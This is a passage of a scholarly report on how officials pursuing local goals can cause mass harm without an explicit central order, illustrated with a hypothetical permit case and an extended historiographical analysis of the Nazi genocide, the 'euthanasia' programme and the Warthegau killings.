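# How many officials pursuing local goals can cause mass harm without a central order

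## What it means for harm to happen without a central order

Large organisations can do serious harm that nobody in them ordered. Officials in separate offices each pursue their own task, such as clearing a backlog or meeting a quota, and together they cause harm that none of their instructions called for. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the outcome. He called this the problem of many hands.

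In its strict form, the claim is that many people contribute to a grave harm while each pursues a local goal, and that no explicit order covers the whole. A local goal is what one office, expert or program works to achieve, as distinct from the combined result. An explicit order is an instruction from the top that names the harmful act. The claim excludes a single official who poisons a river on purpose and a ministry that carries out a written command to poison one.

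Suppose a company wants to store solvents in a riverside warehouse upstream of a town's drinking water intake, and its application passes through four offices. A planner, who aims to decide every case within thirty days, confirms that the zoning allows industry. A water inspector confirms that the warehouse will discharge nothing into the river in normal use. A fire inspector reasonably requires powerful sprinklers. A licensing clerk checks that the file holds all three approvals and issues the permit. Nobody's job includes checking where the sprinkler water would go. Two years later the warehouse catches fire, and water from the sprinklers, which work as intended, washes the solvents into the river and makes several hundred people ill.

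### A scale of central direction

People say "there was no order" about quite different situations. A scale with four steps keeps them apart.

| Step | What comes from the top | In the solvent example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit order | An instruction that names the harmful act | The mayor tells the offices to approve this store and ignore the run-off |
| General authorisation | Permission for a class of acts; subordinates choose the cases and the means | The mayor lets the offices waive checks for any firm that brings jobs |
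| Rewarded aim | A broad goal that superiors reward people for advancing, without saying how | The mayor promotes the office heads who bring in the most jobs |
| No direction at all | Nothing that bears on the harm | The mayor has never heard of the store, and the officials follow their own manuals |

An official who says there was no order may be telling the truth in every row except the top one. But a mayor who promotes officials for delivering jobs at any cost is in a very different position from a mayor who never heard of the store. This report therefore places each of the following historical and modern cases on the scale, sometimes in more than one place, because direction can change over time or differ between acts.

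The closest published parallel is research on armed groups. Wood (2018), in *Rape as a Practice of War*, asks whether commanders ordered or authorised each kind of violence as policy, tolerated it, or effectively prohibited it. The answer can differ between kinds of violence in the same massacre. After US troops killed hundreds of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, soldiers told army investigators that they had understood themselves to be under orders to kill, or at least authorised to. None said this about the rapes that soldiers also committed there. Wood concludes that rape by US troops in Vietnam was frequent because commanders tolerated it and because of social pressures within the soldiers' units.

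The table has no row for toleration because the scale measures what superiors did to bring about a harm, while toleration concerns what they do once they know, or could know, about it. Tolerated violence can therefore rank at the bottom of the scale even when the commander bears heavy responsibility for it. Cohen, Green and Wood (2013) write that commanders tolerate wartime rape more often than they order it, and that those in effective control of their troops are legally liable for it even if they did not order it.

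The steps also overlap. Wood counts slogans such as "we are engaged in total war" as a way to authorise violence without ordering it, but such a slogan could equally announce a rewarded aim if soldiers who act on it get medals. Who counts as "the top" also varies, since, as Wood notes, the commander who sets policy for a particular group of fighters may be a local one. A lieutenant's command is an explicit order to his platoon but not a central order, so placing a case on the scale requires specifying whose direction is meant.

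### Conspiracy, obedience and accident

Conspirators agree on a result and split up the work of reaching it. If the planner, the inspectors and the clerk had secretly decided to poison the town, each would still have had a small task, and the permit file might look exactly the same. The difference is that they would have shared a plan. Wood warns against inferring such a plan from the outcome. When widespread rape comes before the flight of a population, observers presume that commanders adopted it to drive people out. Sometimes commanders did, but Wood insists that showing this purpose requires evidence beyond the fact that people fled.

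In plain obedience, someone is told to do the harmful thing and does it. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order as if he agreed with it, even when he thinks it wrong and has said so. The many-hands claim involves much less submission. The fire inspector in the example asked for bigger sprinklers on her own judgement, which was good by the standards of her office. Real organisations mix obedience with personal judgement, and officials often show a good deal of initiative in carrying out commands.

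This kind of harm is harder to distinguish from accident. The fire may have been pure bad luck, but the check on run-off was missing because of how the town had divided the work, and it would still have been missing for the next application. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that an executive can be at fault without having foreseen the particular mistake of a particular subordinate. It is enough that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish a job fast and safety gets in the way. So a harm can completely surprise everyone who contributed to it and still be fairly predictable to anyone who could see the work at all four desks.

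### Bureaucracy and the divided view

Most of the human cases happened inside bureaucracies. The word is usually an insult in everyday speech, but sociologists use it neutrally for a way of organising work. The standard description comes from Weber's posthumous *Economy and Society*. Each official has a fixed area of duties, and higher offices supervise lower ones. The work relies on written files and general rules that officials can learn, and it usually requires specialised training. Officials receive a salary based mainly on rank and expect to be promoted over their careers. Weber thought this arrangement technically superior to every other, for reasons that included its precision, speed and continuity.

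In Weber's account of bureaucracy, a higher office supervises a lower one but does not simply take over its work. An agency with the power to regulate a matter is also supposed to do so by general rule, rather than by a separate command for each case. Most acts in an ordinary, well-run bureaucracy therefore have no explicit order behind them. A licensing clerk, for example, acts under general authorisation all day. An investigator who finds no order for a harmful decision has learned little, because the harmless decisions in the same files lack one too. Where superiors choose whom to promote, they can also steer subordinates without telling them anything, since ambitious subordinates have every reason to guess what their superiors would like.

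Division of labour keeps each participant from seeing the whole of what they are doing together. Bauman (1989), in *Modernity and the Holocaust*, takes this idea from the philosopher John Lachs, who observed that in modern life other people perform many of our actions for us. The person who wants an act done never experiences doing it, and the person who does it regards it as somebody else's. Lachs thought that there is therefore often "no person and no group that planned or caused it all". Bauman's own example is an arms factory whose workers rejoice that new orders have saved their jobs, while sincerely lamenting the massacres in the war those orders supply. He also quotes the historian Raul Hilberg's remark that most of the bureaucrats who took part in the Holocaust "composed memoranda, drew up blueprints, talked on the telephone".

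Bauman cites Herbert Kelman's view that moral inhibitions against atrocity wear away under three conditions, alone or together: official orders authorise the violence, rules and fixed roles make it routine, and propaganda dehumanises the victims. Violence can become routine without an order that names the harm.

Responsibility also becomes harder to trace over time. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) points out that decisions pass through committees and across several desks. New members follow existing practice, or what they believe it to be. They also add their own ideas but often leave before anyone acts on them, so an organisation's conduct is often a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

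Bauman claims that nothing in modern bureaucracy's rules of efficiency would prevent mass murder. He also claims that the bureaucratic habit of treating society as a set of problems to be solved made such a "solution" seem reasonable, and so made officials more likely to choose it. He does not claim that bureaucracy must end this way. His argument assumes a good deal about what officials were thinking. A water inspector who never saw the sprinkler plan is in a different position from one who saw it and decided that it was another department's problem, though the file may look the same in both cases. A theory of organisations cannot settle which of the two an official resembles. That is a question of fact, and historians have argued over it for decades in the case of the Nazi state.

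### Contribution, responsibility, accountability and liability

When the townspeople ask who is responsible for the poisoned water, they may have any of four things in mind.

Causal contribution is the weakest of them. The company could not have got its permit without all four offices, so each official helped cause the illness. Very little follows from this alone. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats the scholar Melvin Dubnick's example of a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty. The passenger may be responsible for the marriage of the two people who meet across it, but nobody will call that passenger to account.

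On the standard view, which Thompson adopts, a person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission is a cause of it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The licensing clerk, who saw three approvals and had no reason to doubt them, has a good excuse. The water inspector has a poor one if he read the fire plan and kept quiet because a query would have delayed him by a week. Philosophers and courts have more precise tests for cases in which no single person's choice decided the result. Thompson thinks that investigators could find many more blameworthy individuals than they usually do. He also thinks that, even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm may be larger than all the individual faults put together, as it would be here, where a few minutes of carelessness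 contributed to several hundred people getting sick.

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which a person must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may then face consequences, though they need not. Publishing the permit file on the town's website would provide transparency, but Bovens would not count it as accountability because nobody has to answer to a forum. People can also be held accountable for decisions that were not their fault, as when a head of licensing who took up the post a year after the permit was issued might still have to explain it to the town council.

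Bovens lists four strategies for deciding whom the council should summon, which is the practical side of the problem of many hands. The council can treat the organisation as a single actor, which avoids having to sort out who did what. It can call the most senior official, who then takes the blame for everyone below. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which is quick but, in Bovens's view, rarely fair. Or it can judge each official by his or her own contribution, which Bovens considers morally far more adequate, though someone must reconstruct those contributions.

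Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. The law might make the company pay for clean water even though it built exactly what the inspectors asked for. Organisations as well as people can be liable. Bovens reported in 2007 that most Western countries accepted corporate liability in civil, administrative and criminal law, but that most European states exempted public bodies from criminal liability. Only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted it for both central and local government.

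Writers use "accountability" and "responsible" inconsistently. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. "Responsible" can mean that someone has been given a task or that someone caused its failure. The water inspector was responsible for the river in the first sense before anything had gone wrong.

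### Kinds of evidence

Bureaucracies keep written records, which historians can use to trace who proposed a measure, who read the proposal and how superiors responded. These records are the best evidence for placing a case on the scale. They are weaker evidence that an order never existed, since leaders can give orders aloud and officials can burn documents.

Researchers can use statistics to compare hundreds of officials and test whether those with more to gain from promotion did more harm. Such a pattern supports the view that officials caused harm while pursuing an aim that was rewarded. It cannot establish what any particular official knew or wanted, and Wood's warning against inferring purposes from effects applies here.

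Official inquiries can question people while they still remember events, and can trace a decision across several organisations, but internal politics can affect what they report. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and produced a 567-page report, yet it deliberately avoided assigning individual blame. Thompson quotes one of its co-chairs as later saying that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". When an inquiry blames "the system", it may have found that no individual was much at fault, or its members may have agreed not to investigate individual fault.

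Laboratory experimenters can change one thing at a time, such as whether a person decides alone or in a group, so they can come closer to showing cause than anyone working from archives. But the stakes in these experiments are small, participants know each other only briefly, and no one's career depends on what they decide.

The newest evidence concerns AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Where engineers have kept full logs, they can trace the messages and commands in far more detail than a historian can usually recover from an office. But the incidents are few and recent, and a finding about many copies of one program may not apply to human officials.

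## Archives of the Nazi state: initiative from below and direction from above

The Nazi state murdered between five and six million Jews, most of them from 1941 to 1944. Historians have argued for decades about how much of this Hitler planned and how much grew out of his subordinates' own initiative. Intentionalists hold that the Holocaust carried out an aim Hitler had held from early on, while functionalists hold that it grew step by step out of the workings and rivalries of the Nazi state. If the strictest functionalists were right, the Holocaust would be the worst known case of mass harm without a central order.

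### Two accounts of the same crime

Intentionalists begin with Hitler's antisemitism, which stood at the centre of his worldview. On 30 January 1939 he told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that a new war would end in the destruction of Europe's Jews, and intentionalists usually take the speech as an announcement of intent. In their view, he expelled Jews in the 1930s because he could not yet do worse, and the war gave him the means. A First Things reviewer of Christopher Browning's history *The Origins of the Final Solution* bases a version of this argument on population figures. Germany had about 500,000 Jews in 1933. The conquest of western Poland brought over two million more under Hitler's rule, and the invasion of the Soviet Union stood to add another five million. The reviewer finds it very hard to believe that Hitler planned that invasion without contemplating genocide. Some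 historians go further. According to Ian Kershaw's *Improvised Genocide* (1992), Helmut Krausnick argued most vehemently that the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the killing squads that followed the army into the Soviet Union, received an oral order before the invasion to exterminate all Soviet Jews.

Functionalists start from the question of why systematic murder began in 1941. As Hans Mommsen explained in the interview *The "Functionalist" and the "Intentionalist" Schools of Thought* (1997), the ideas of Nazi antisemites cannot answer it by themselves, because they hardly differed from those of their predecessors in the late nineteenth century. Until 1938, and possibly 1939, even Hitler relied on forced emigration. Mommsen therefore interprets the threat in the Reichstag speech as an attempt to make Western governments pay for the Jews to leave. In the same passage Hitler said that the world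 had room enough for a Jewish state, and an envoy of his minister Hermann Göring was then negotiating over emigration in London. Mommsen has more trouble explaining why Hitler, who seldom quoted himself, kept returning to the threat during the war. Part of his answer is that Hitler had watched it many times in a propaganda film, but this is a weak explanation for a habit that Mommsen himself calls very exceptional.

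Neither school disputes Hitler's responsibility. Mommsen said that Hitler's hatred underlay the whole escalation and that Hitler continuously pushed the Holocaust forward. The schools disagree about how that hatred became a programme of murder, and whether Hitler had to direct the programme or only encourage the people who built it. By 1997 Mommsen thought the distinction between the schools had lost much of its relevance, because historians on each side had adopted arguments from the other.

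No written order from Hitler to murder the Jews of Europe survives, and Mommsen was convinced that he never issued one. But Hitler often gave oral orders to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, the party force that controlled the police and the camps. Agendas survive for some of the two men's meetings, but no minutes do. Kershaw notes that the only direct record of Hitler's September 1941 order to deport German Jews to the east is a letter Himmler sent to a provincial governor. An order could therefore easily leave no record, and the lack of a written one for the murder doesn't show whether Hitler decided on it.

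### How one measure led to a harsher one

Mommsen called the escalation cumulative radicalisation, meaning that each measure created problems that officials answered with a harsher one. It started with offices whose duties overlapped. Party and state competed at every level, and neither had clear internal boundaries. A cabinet would ordinarily settle the resulting disputes, but Hitler's had stopped meeting by early 1938. Kershaw, in *Working Towards the Führer* (1993), describes how even Hans Lammers, the only link between Hitler and the ministries, had to beg in October 1938 for an appointment to report on urgent matters that had been accumulating since 4 September. When Hitler did give instructions, he coordinated them so poorly that rival chiefs could each cite one in their favour.

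Party activists had meanwhile lost most of their influence over government because established interests blocked them in nearly every field. No powerful interest protected the Jews, so the activists took out their frustration on them, and civil servants tended to steer it in that direction. The activists risked little because Hitler prevented the courts from punishing radicals, even when they had committed crimes. Their violence, together with the failures of official policy, produced emergencies. Offices that agreed on little else agreed on getting rid of the Jews, and a harsher measure was often the only response they could all accept.

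The pogrom of 9 November 1938, in which Nazis across Germany attacked Jews and wrecked their shops and synagogues, is Mommsen's main pre-war example. After Germany annexed Austria that spring, about 8,000 Jewish shops and small businesses in Vienna went to party members. The party treasurer kept branches in Germany short of money, and they wanted Jewish property too. Then the Gestapo, the secret police, tried to push 16,000 Polish Jews over the border, but Polish officials refused to let them in. Mommsen thinks the regime needed to make up for this loss of prestige, and that this helps explain why it overreacted when Herschel Grynszpan, a young Polish Jew, shot a German diplomat in Paris.

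Afterwards the party wanted Jewish property, while Göring, who ran the economic plan for rearmament, wanted foreign currency to buy raw materials. Himmler and his deputy Reinhard Heydrich wanted faster emigration. But they agreed to exclude Jews from the economy altogether, and Göring put Heydrich in charge of the "Jewish Question". The regime still hoped that Western powers would pay for the emigration of Jews whose property it was taking.

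Mommsen stresses that Hitler kept his distance from the pogrom. Hitler did not mention it in his speech to the press on 10 November, and he interrupted Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, when Goebbels tried to report on it at dinner. Kershaw cites better evidence from recovered parts of Goebbels's diary. Goebbels instigated the pogrom, but the diary makes it clear that Hitler approved the most radical measures, both on the night and in its aftermath. Hitler therefore gave general authorisation, and local party men chose the victims and the means. The rivalries Mommsen describes explain why so many people were ready to join in, and why the offices then fought over the proceeds.

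The failed resettlement schemes fit his account better. After conquering Poland, Germany annexed its western provinces and set up an occupation regime called the Generalgouvernement in most of the rest of its share. Himmler's officials brought ethnic Germans from the Baltic states and elsewhere to the annexed provinces, and planned to get homes and farms for them by expelling Poles and Jews eastwards. Browning (2004), in *The Origins of the Final Solution*, traces a succession of expulsion plans from 1939 to 1941 and the curbs that superiors imposed early in 1940. From the Warthegau, the largest annexed province, officials deported 87,883 people in the first half of December 1939 and another 40,128 the following February and March, far fewer than the Nazis wanted to remove.

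Officials set up the Lodz ghetto to hold Jews until they could expel them. Friedrich Uebelhoer, who governed the Lodz district, put the number of Jews there at about 320,000 and called the ghetto a transitional measure. The expulsion did not happen. The inhabitants starved, disease spread, and in the summer of 1941 Nazi leaders in the Warthegau explicitly raised the possibility of killing them. Mommsen estimates that leading organisers of the murder, such as Adolf Eichmann, had originally devoted about 80 per cent of their work to resettlement and only 10 per cent to Jewish policy. When resettlement failed, he says, killing the Jews became a kind of compensatory task.

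On the scale of central direction, the expulsions mostly fit the level of a rewarded aim, since Hitler wanted German provinces and left others to work out how to get them. Yet officials who had created an emergency by shutting people up without enough food could have fed them. They kept choosing the crueller course because the regime had ruled out the humane ones, and Mommsen himself traces that hostility to Hitler. Cumulative radicalisation explains the pace and improvised form of events much better than it explains why the escalation always ran in the same direction.

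### Working towards the Führer

Kershaw used a minor speech to explain how initiative from below was linked to direction from above. In February 1934 Werner Willikens, state secretary in the Ministry of Food, told an audience that the Führer could hardly dictate from above everything he intended to achieve. Everybody therefore had a duty "to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". He said that anyone who got this wrong would notice soon enough, while those who got it right would one day have the finest reward of suddenly seeing what they had done confirmed in law.

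Kershaw thinks this explains how a dictator who disliked paperwork could see his aims advance so fast. He gives Hitler three functions. As unifier, Hitler stood for an idea vague enough to hold together quarrelling Nazis and the conservatives in the army, business and the civil service. As activator, he stirred all of them to act in his name. As enabler, he backed almost any cruelty that furthered his broad aims, unless the timing was bad. The activator role corresponds to a rewarded aim. The enabler role comes close to general authorisation, except that Hitler often gave permission after the act.

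Kershaw bases this on Weber's distinction between bureaucratic authority and charismatic authority, which depends on followers' belief in a leader's mission. In his view, the Nazis imposed charismatic authority on an existing bureaucracy. Officials kept their posts and procedures, but the Führer's presumed will counted for more than the law that had limited their powers. Kershaw adds in a later biography, in a passage reproduced on a University of Oregon teaching page, that rival offices and individuals competed to anticipate Hitler's will because that was the way to gain power and advancement.

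Party functionaries and SS men worked towards the Führer directly, by trying to carry out what they took to be his wishes. Others did so indirectly, while pursuing ends of their own. Kershaw's examples include a small businessman who ruins a competitor by casting doubt on his "Aryan" descent and a citizen who settles a score by denouncing a neighbour to the Gestapo. Such acts served Nazi ideology whether or not the people who committed them cared about it. Because these people were pursuing local goals, Kershaw's account comes close to the problem of many hands.

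The indirect form is so broad that it covers almost anyone who profited from the regime, which makes it hard to disprove. Willikens complained in his speech that individuals had very often simply waited for orders, and he expected the same in future. The speech is good evidence of what an ambitious official wanted others to do in 1934, but weaker evidence that most of them did it, so the case has to rest on what particular officials did.

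### A killing programme with a signature

Hitler did authorise one programme of mass murder in writing. In late October 1939 he signed a few typed lines on his private headed paper and backdated them to 1 September, the day the war began. Stanisław Kłodzinski, a physician and Auschwitz survivor, gives the contents in *Attempts to exterminate the Polish people under the pretext of fighting tuberculosis*. Hitler charged Philipp Bouhler, the head of his private chancellery, and the physician Karl Brandt with extending the powers of designated doctors so that they could grant a "mercy" death to patients they judged incurable. He expressly ruled out a law or a decree. The secret note was the programme's only legal basis.

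The organisers divided up the work much as any agency would. One body sent out and collected questionnaires about asylum patients, another managed the money, and a transport company moved the patients to the gas chambers. Medical experts read the forms and decided who should die. One of them, Hermann Pfannmüller, processed 2,109 questionnaires between 14 November and 1 December 1940, more than a hundred a day. By mid-1941 the organisers had killed over 70,000 people.

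This is an unusually pure case of general authorisation, because Hitler named the act and left the choice of victims to the doctors. It also shows that signed authorisation from the top can coexist with initiative from below, since Kershaw counts the doctors who rushed to nominate their patients among those indirectly working towards the Führer.

As protests grew, Hitler also told Brandt orally to discontinue the programme. Kłodzinski dates this to August 1940, but Kershaw and the reviewer in First Things both say the killing continued until mid-1941. Even after the order, doctors went on murdering disabled children, and the SS extended the method to prisoners in the concentration camps. Still, the oral order was enough to halt the central operation against adult German patients, which means that radicalisation could be stopped from above, at least where the regime feared German opinion.

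### Greiser and the Warthegau

The governor to whom Himmler wrote in September 1941 was Arthur Greiser, who ruled the Warthegau for the state and was also its Gauleiter, the party's regional chief. Hitler said he asked only that his Gauleiters in the east be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Kershaw says this was enough to set off a competition in brutality between Greiser and his arch-rival Albert Forster in neighbouring West Prussia, each of whom wanted to report success first, though Hitler allegedly wanted the opposite of such a competition. At this stage the Warthegau is a clear case of a rewarded aim. Broszat's *Nationalsozialistische Polenpolitik 1939-1945* also documents how destructively German authorities worked against one another in occupied Poland.

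Hitler's deportation order of September 1941 then made Greiser's province harder to run by worsening a crisis that was partly of local making. Under the order, Lodz was to take German Jews into a ghetto that was already starving. A catalogue entry in the Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *Dokumentenverzeichnis* records that the district governor complained to Himmler on 4 October about the plan to send 20,000 Jews and 5,000 Roma and Sinti there. The transports came anyway, and in early December an SS unit began to gas Jews in vans at Chelmno, the first extermination camp. The same unit had earlier carried out "euthanasia" killings in the province, according to *Mass Killing Unit of Warthegau* (2017) on Holocaust Controversies, a blog that reproduces documents.

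On 1 May 1942 Greiser wrote to Himmler that the "special treatment" of about 100,000 Jews in his province, the regime's euphemism for killing them, would be finished within two or three months. Kershaw takes the operation as Greiser's own recommendation and as the start of the "Final Solution" in the Warthegau. The letter alone does not establish that much, because it refers to an approval that Himmler had already given, in agreement with Heydrich, and the gassing had been going on for nearly five months. Greiser may have asked for the killing, as Kershaw thinks, but his superiors in Berlin had given at least general authorisation. By 9 June the SS had killed about 55,000 Jews from the Lodz ghetto. Hitler had promoted Greiser within the SS on 30 January 1942, less than two months after the Chelmno death camp opened. The promotion looks like a reward, but nothing in the record ties it to the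 murders.

In the same letter Greiser made a new proposal. About 230,000 Poles in his province had tuberculosis, he wrote, some 35,000 of them in its open, infectious form, and they were infecting German settlers. He asked permission to kill those whom a public health officer certified as incurable, using the unit that was about to finish with the Jews. The proposal moved through several offices:

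- On 3 May Wilhelm Koppe, the SS and police chief in the Warthegau, urged Himmler's office to support it.
- Himmler's office replied that it had asked the Security Police for an opinion and that, as the records of the Nuremberg Military Tribunal show, the final decision would rest with Hitler.
- On 9 June the chief of the Security Police reported that he had no scruples about it, but wanted to discuss the details so that the killing would attract as little attention as possible.
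- On 27 June Himmler told Greiser that he had no objection.
- On 18 November Kurt Blome, deputy head of the Reich's public health administration, who had helped to prepare the plan, asked Greiser to make sure that Hitler really agreed.

Blome set out three courses: killing the seriously ill, isolating them strictly, or creating a reservation for all tuberculosis patients. He called the first the simplest, but pointed out that Hitler had stopped the killing in the asylums and might think this plan politically unwise. He raised no moral objection to it, though he also warned that it would give Germany's enemies excellent propaganda, especially among Catholic Italians and the world's doctors.

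Greiser complained to Himmler on 21 November that Blome had raised this only after months of joint preparation. He added that he did not believe "the Führer needs to be asked again in this matter". He wrote that when he and Hitler last discussed the Jews, Hitler had told him to proceed according to his own judgement.

This remark is the most direct evidence in this affair of permission from Hitler, but Greiser had reason to exaggerate it because he wanted to avoid a consultation that might go against him. If he reported the conversation accurately, Hitler gave him general authority over the lives of the Jews in his province, and Greiser extended it to cover Poles. Himmler did not accept that extension, and on 3 December he dropped the plan because of Blome's arguments.

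Kershaw uses the episode to illustrate the licence that Hitler gave his party bosses. It also suggests that superiors had more control than Kershaw's phrase "unstoppable radicalisation" allows. Greiser, the local chief, proposed mass murder, and the police and Himmler approved, but a single letter about bad publicity stopped it. Himmler heeded no such letter about the 100,000 Jews, if anyone sent one. Since Greiser pressed for both killings, the difference lies in what his superiors were willing to permit rather than in the amount of initiative from below.

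### What the leaders decided in 1941 and 1942

Greiser's files contain requests from his province and his superiors' replies. For the genocide as a whole, historians have to piece the sequence together. Longerich (2005) describes the laborious work of reconstructing particular executions and deportations from fragments left by the apparatus that carried them out. Most historians now find a series of decisions rather than the single decision that earlier writers looked for.

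In Browning's account, as summarised in First Things, Hitler ordered the genocide of Soviet Jews in the euphoria of apparent victory. The reviewer gives the date as August to October 1941 and calls it today's consensus. When victory slipped away that autumn, the regime turned to the other Jews under its control. Browning finds it inconceivable that this could have happened without Hitler's knowledge and approval, although he calls Hitler's orders "vague and inexplicit". *The Origins of Operation Reinhard* argues for an additional step. It dates the decision to murder the Soviet Jews to July or August 1941, and the decision on the 2.5 million Jews of the Generalgouvernement to the end of September or beginning of October, about the same time as the decision on the Warthegau. It places Hitler's final decision after these.

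Even documents signed at the top can originate lower down. On 31 July 1941 Göring signed a mandate for Heydrich to prepare an overall "solution" to the Jewish question. Several historians date the start of the "Final Solution" from it, while others, including Mommsen, do not. Kershaw notes that the text certainly came from Heydrich's own headquarters and that Eichmann very probably drafted it. The mandate still needed Göring's signature, and being written by Heydrich's staff made it no weaker as a general authorisation.

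The September deportation order was different because Hitler explicitly ordered the deportation. Kershaw thinks it probable that Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied east, pressed him to do so as revenge for Stalin's deportation of the Volga Germans. That would again be a subordinate's initiative, though it needed Hitler's agreement. The order did not mention murder, but Kershaw agrees with the historian Philippe Burrin that deciding to deport Europe's Jews was tantamount to deciding to kill them, since the receiving territories had nowhere to put them. On 25 October an official in Rosenberg's ministry wrote to the German commissar in the Baltic that there were no objections to gassing Jews who were unfit for work. In December the ministry told him that economic considerations should play no part in the matter, which left him with general authorisation in writing.

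Heydrich met senior ministry officials at a villa on the Wannsee in Berlin on 20 January 1942. The Chelmno extermination camp had been running for more than six weeks and the Einsatzgruppen had shot hundreds of thousands of people, so nobody can have decided at the conference to begin the killing. Mommsen says its purposes were to define which Jews to deport and to settle how to transport them. The officials postponed the definition to another meeting in March. One of them, Wilhelm Kritzinger of the Reich Chancellery, told a colleague that the whole thing had come to nothing. Ten days later Heydrich was still describing to his staff in Prague a vast camp region by the Arctic Ocean for Europe's 11 million Jews.

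Mommsen concludes that the methods of annihilation were far from clear even then. He may be right about the methods, but Kritzinger's remark is one man's second-hand impression, and Heydrich may have been telling his staff a cover story. Mommsen himself reports that in 1942 the party leadership withdrew an instruction hinting at harsh measures and told its officials to say instead that the Jews were going east to work. The conference is also a problem for his claim that the regime had no forum for settling disputes between offices, since Heydrich had convened one on this subject.

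In July 1942 Himmler ordered his subordinates to clear the Generalgouvernement of Jews by the end of the year. By then clearing meant killing, so this was an explicit order for mass murder from the head of the SS, whatever Hitler had said to him. The strict claim of mass harm without a central order therefore fails for the genocide across Europe as a whole. It is more plausible for the ghettos of the Warthegau between 1940 and the summer of 1941, when officials let the inhabitants starve and then began to suggest killing them. Mommsen placed the turning point no earlier than April 1942, later than most historians do, and admitted that his position was rather isolated.

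### Civil servants who adapted twice

Genocide also needed ministries that would draft regulations. Historians often say that German civil servants "coordinated themselves" in 1933, meaning that they adapted to the new regime of their own accord. Most recent studies explain this by Nazi sympathies, or by a conservatism close enough to Nazism. O'Byrne (2022) disputes this explanation in *'Self-Coordination' and Its Origins* by comparing 1933 with the revolution of 1918 and 1919.

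O'Byrne's main example for 1933 is Franz Schlegelberger, state secretary in the justice ministry. After a Dutch anarchist set fire to the Reichstag, Hitler wanted him executed, although the law at the time prescribed only prison for arson. Schlegelberger objected in cabinet that a civilised state does not punish people under laws passed after the deed. On 24 March, less than three weeks later, he presented the cabinet with the retroactive law that made the execution possible. Nazi organisations were threatening to take over his ministry's work, and O'Byrne suggests that the ministry could hope to keep that work by meeting the new leaders' demands.

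In October 1918, with defeat approaching, the party leaders in parliament demanded an end to the Kaiser's personal rule. Although many senior officials disliked the idea, Theodor Lewald, under-secretary in the interior office, and his team turned the demands into law in a single day, making the chancellor answerable to parliament and putting the army under civilian control. Officials trained under the monarchy thus helped to build a democracy that the civil service helped to destroy fifteen years later. O'Byrne concludes that conviction cannot be the main explanation for officials' conduct. Organisations keep going by rewarding members with pay and status for doing what is expected of them, so they do not need members who share their goals.

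This supports the indirect half of Kershaw's account. An official who wants to protect his ministry has a local goal, and he can pursue it by serving a murderous government. But O'Byrne's evidence concerns legislation at moments of regime change, several years before the genocide, so it cannot show why officials later cooperated in mass murder. His comparison also gives more weight to direction from above than to initiative from below. If much the same kind of official worked for democracy in 1918 and for dictatorship in 1933, the officials' habits cannot explain why the outcomes differed, since it was the people giving them their aims who had changed.

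### Structures and culprits

The historians Dan Diner, Ulrich Herbert and Nicolas Berg have objected to functionalism on moral as well as factual grounds. They charge that it replaces culprits with structures. Berg accused Mommsen personally of failing to break with the attitudes of older German historians and of portraying accomplices in the crime as passive partners.

Some of Mommsen's phrasing is open to the complaint. In the 1997 interview he says that a process of radicalisation "set in" and that the killing programme became "self-propelling". Such sentences have no perpetrator in them, and they make it hard to ask what a particular person could have done otherwise. That question is unavoidable in the case of the tuberculosis plan, because Himmler and Blome were able to stop a mass killing and did so.

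Mommsen took Berg's criticism as a settling of scores. He had already largely answered it in the interview, where he said that Hitler created the conditions but did not act alone. He named Himmler, Heydrich, Eichmann and the SS commander Odilo Globocnik as the driving force, together with leading generals and diplomats. He thought the real evasion was the common habit among senior civil servants of treating Himmler as the main culprit, because it exonerated everyone who had helped indirectly. On this view, studying structures implicates more people. Mommsen also emphasised structures because he wanted to know how to prevent similar crimes. He believed that any ruler can find an ideology to justify violence, but that the collapse of legal and institutional restraints makes terror possible.

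Functionalism extends the group of people whose conduct needs explaining well beyond Hitler and the SS, but identifying them is only a start. Mommsen's explanation depends on claims about what officials knew and wanted, and a description of how their offices competed cannot show what any individual official knew or wanted.

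## Expert planners and desk officials: what they proposed, knew and wanted

Historians studying what officials below the Nazi leadership thought have concentrated on the economists, demographers and administrators who made plans for occupied Poland, and on the staff of Adolf Eichmann's office in Berlin, which organised the deportations. They disagree about whether the planners' advice led to the killing or only supplied reasons for a policy that others had set. They also disagree about whether Eichmann's staff believed in what they were doing, and whether it mattered if they did.

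### The economics of "surplus population"

Götz Aly and Susanne Heim argued in *Vordenker der Vernichtung* (1991) that the Holocaust had a mainly economic purpose. In his 2004 review of the English edition, *Architects of Annihilation*, Jeremy Noakes explains that they treat the Holocaust as part of a larger "negative population policy". German experts wanted to reorganise Europe's economy around an optimum population size, which meant getting rid of people they considered unproductive.

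The planners reasoned roughly that the Polish countryside held more people than its farms needed, and that more efficient farming would put many of them out of work. They thought industry and commerce could absorb the most productive, but small Jewish businesses already dominated the trades into which they wanted to move these people. Removing the Jews would make room for a new Polish lower middle class, and the planners expected to get rid of the remaining rural people, whom they considered unproductive, as well. On this account, the Jews came first because Nazi racism had made them the easiest group to remove, but the economic argument also applied to millions of other people.

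Aly and Heim trace the first trial of this policy to Vienna, where in 1938 officials closed many Jewish businesses and so relieved the remaining shopkeepers of competition. Reiss (1995), in a hostile review of *Vordenker der Vernichtung*, summarises their claim that Göring's experts then exported this "Vienna model" to the Netherlands, the Generalgouvernement and other occupied territories. In Mommsen's account, the same seizures look much more like plunder, because party members received thousands of the shops.

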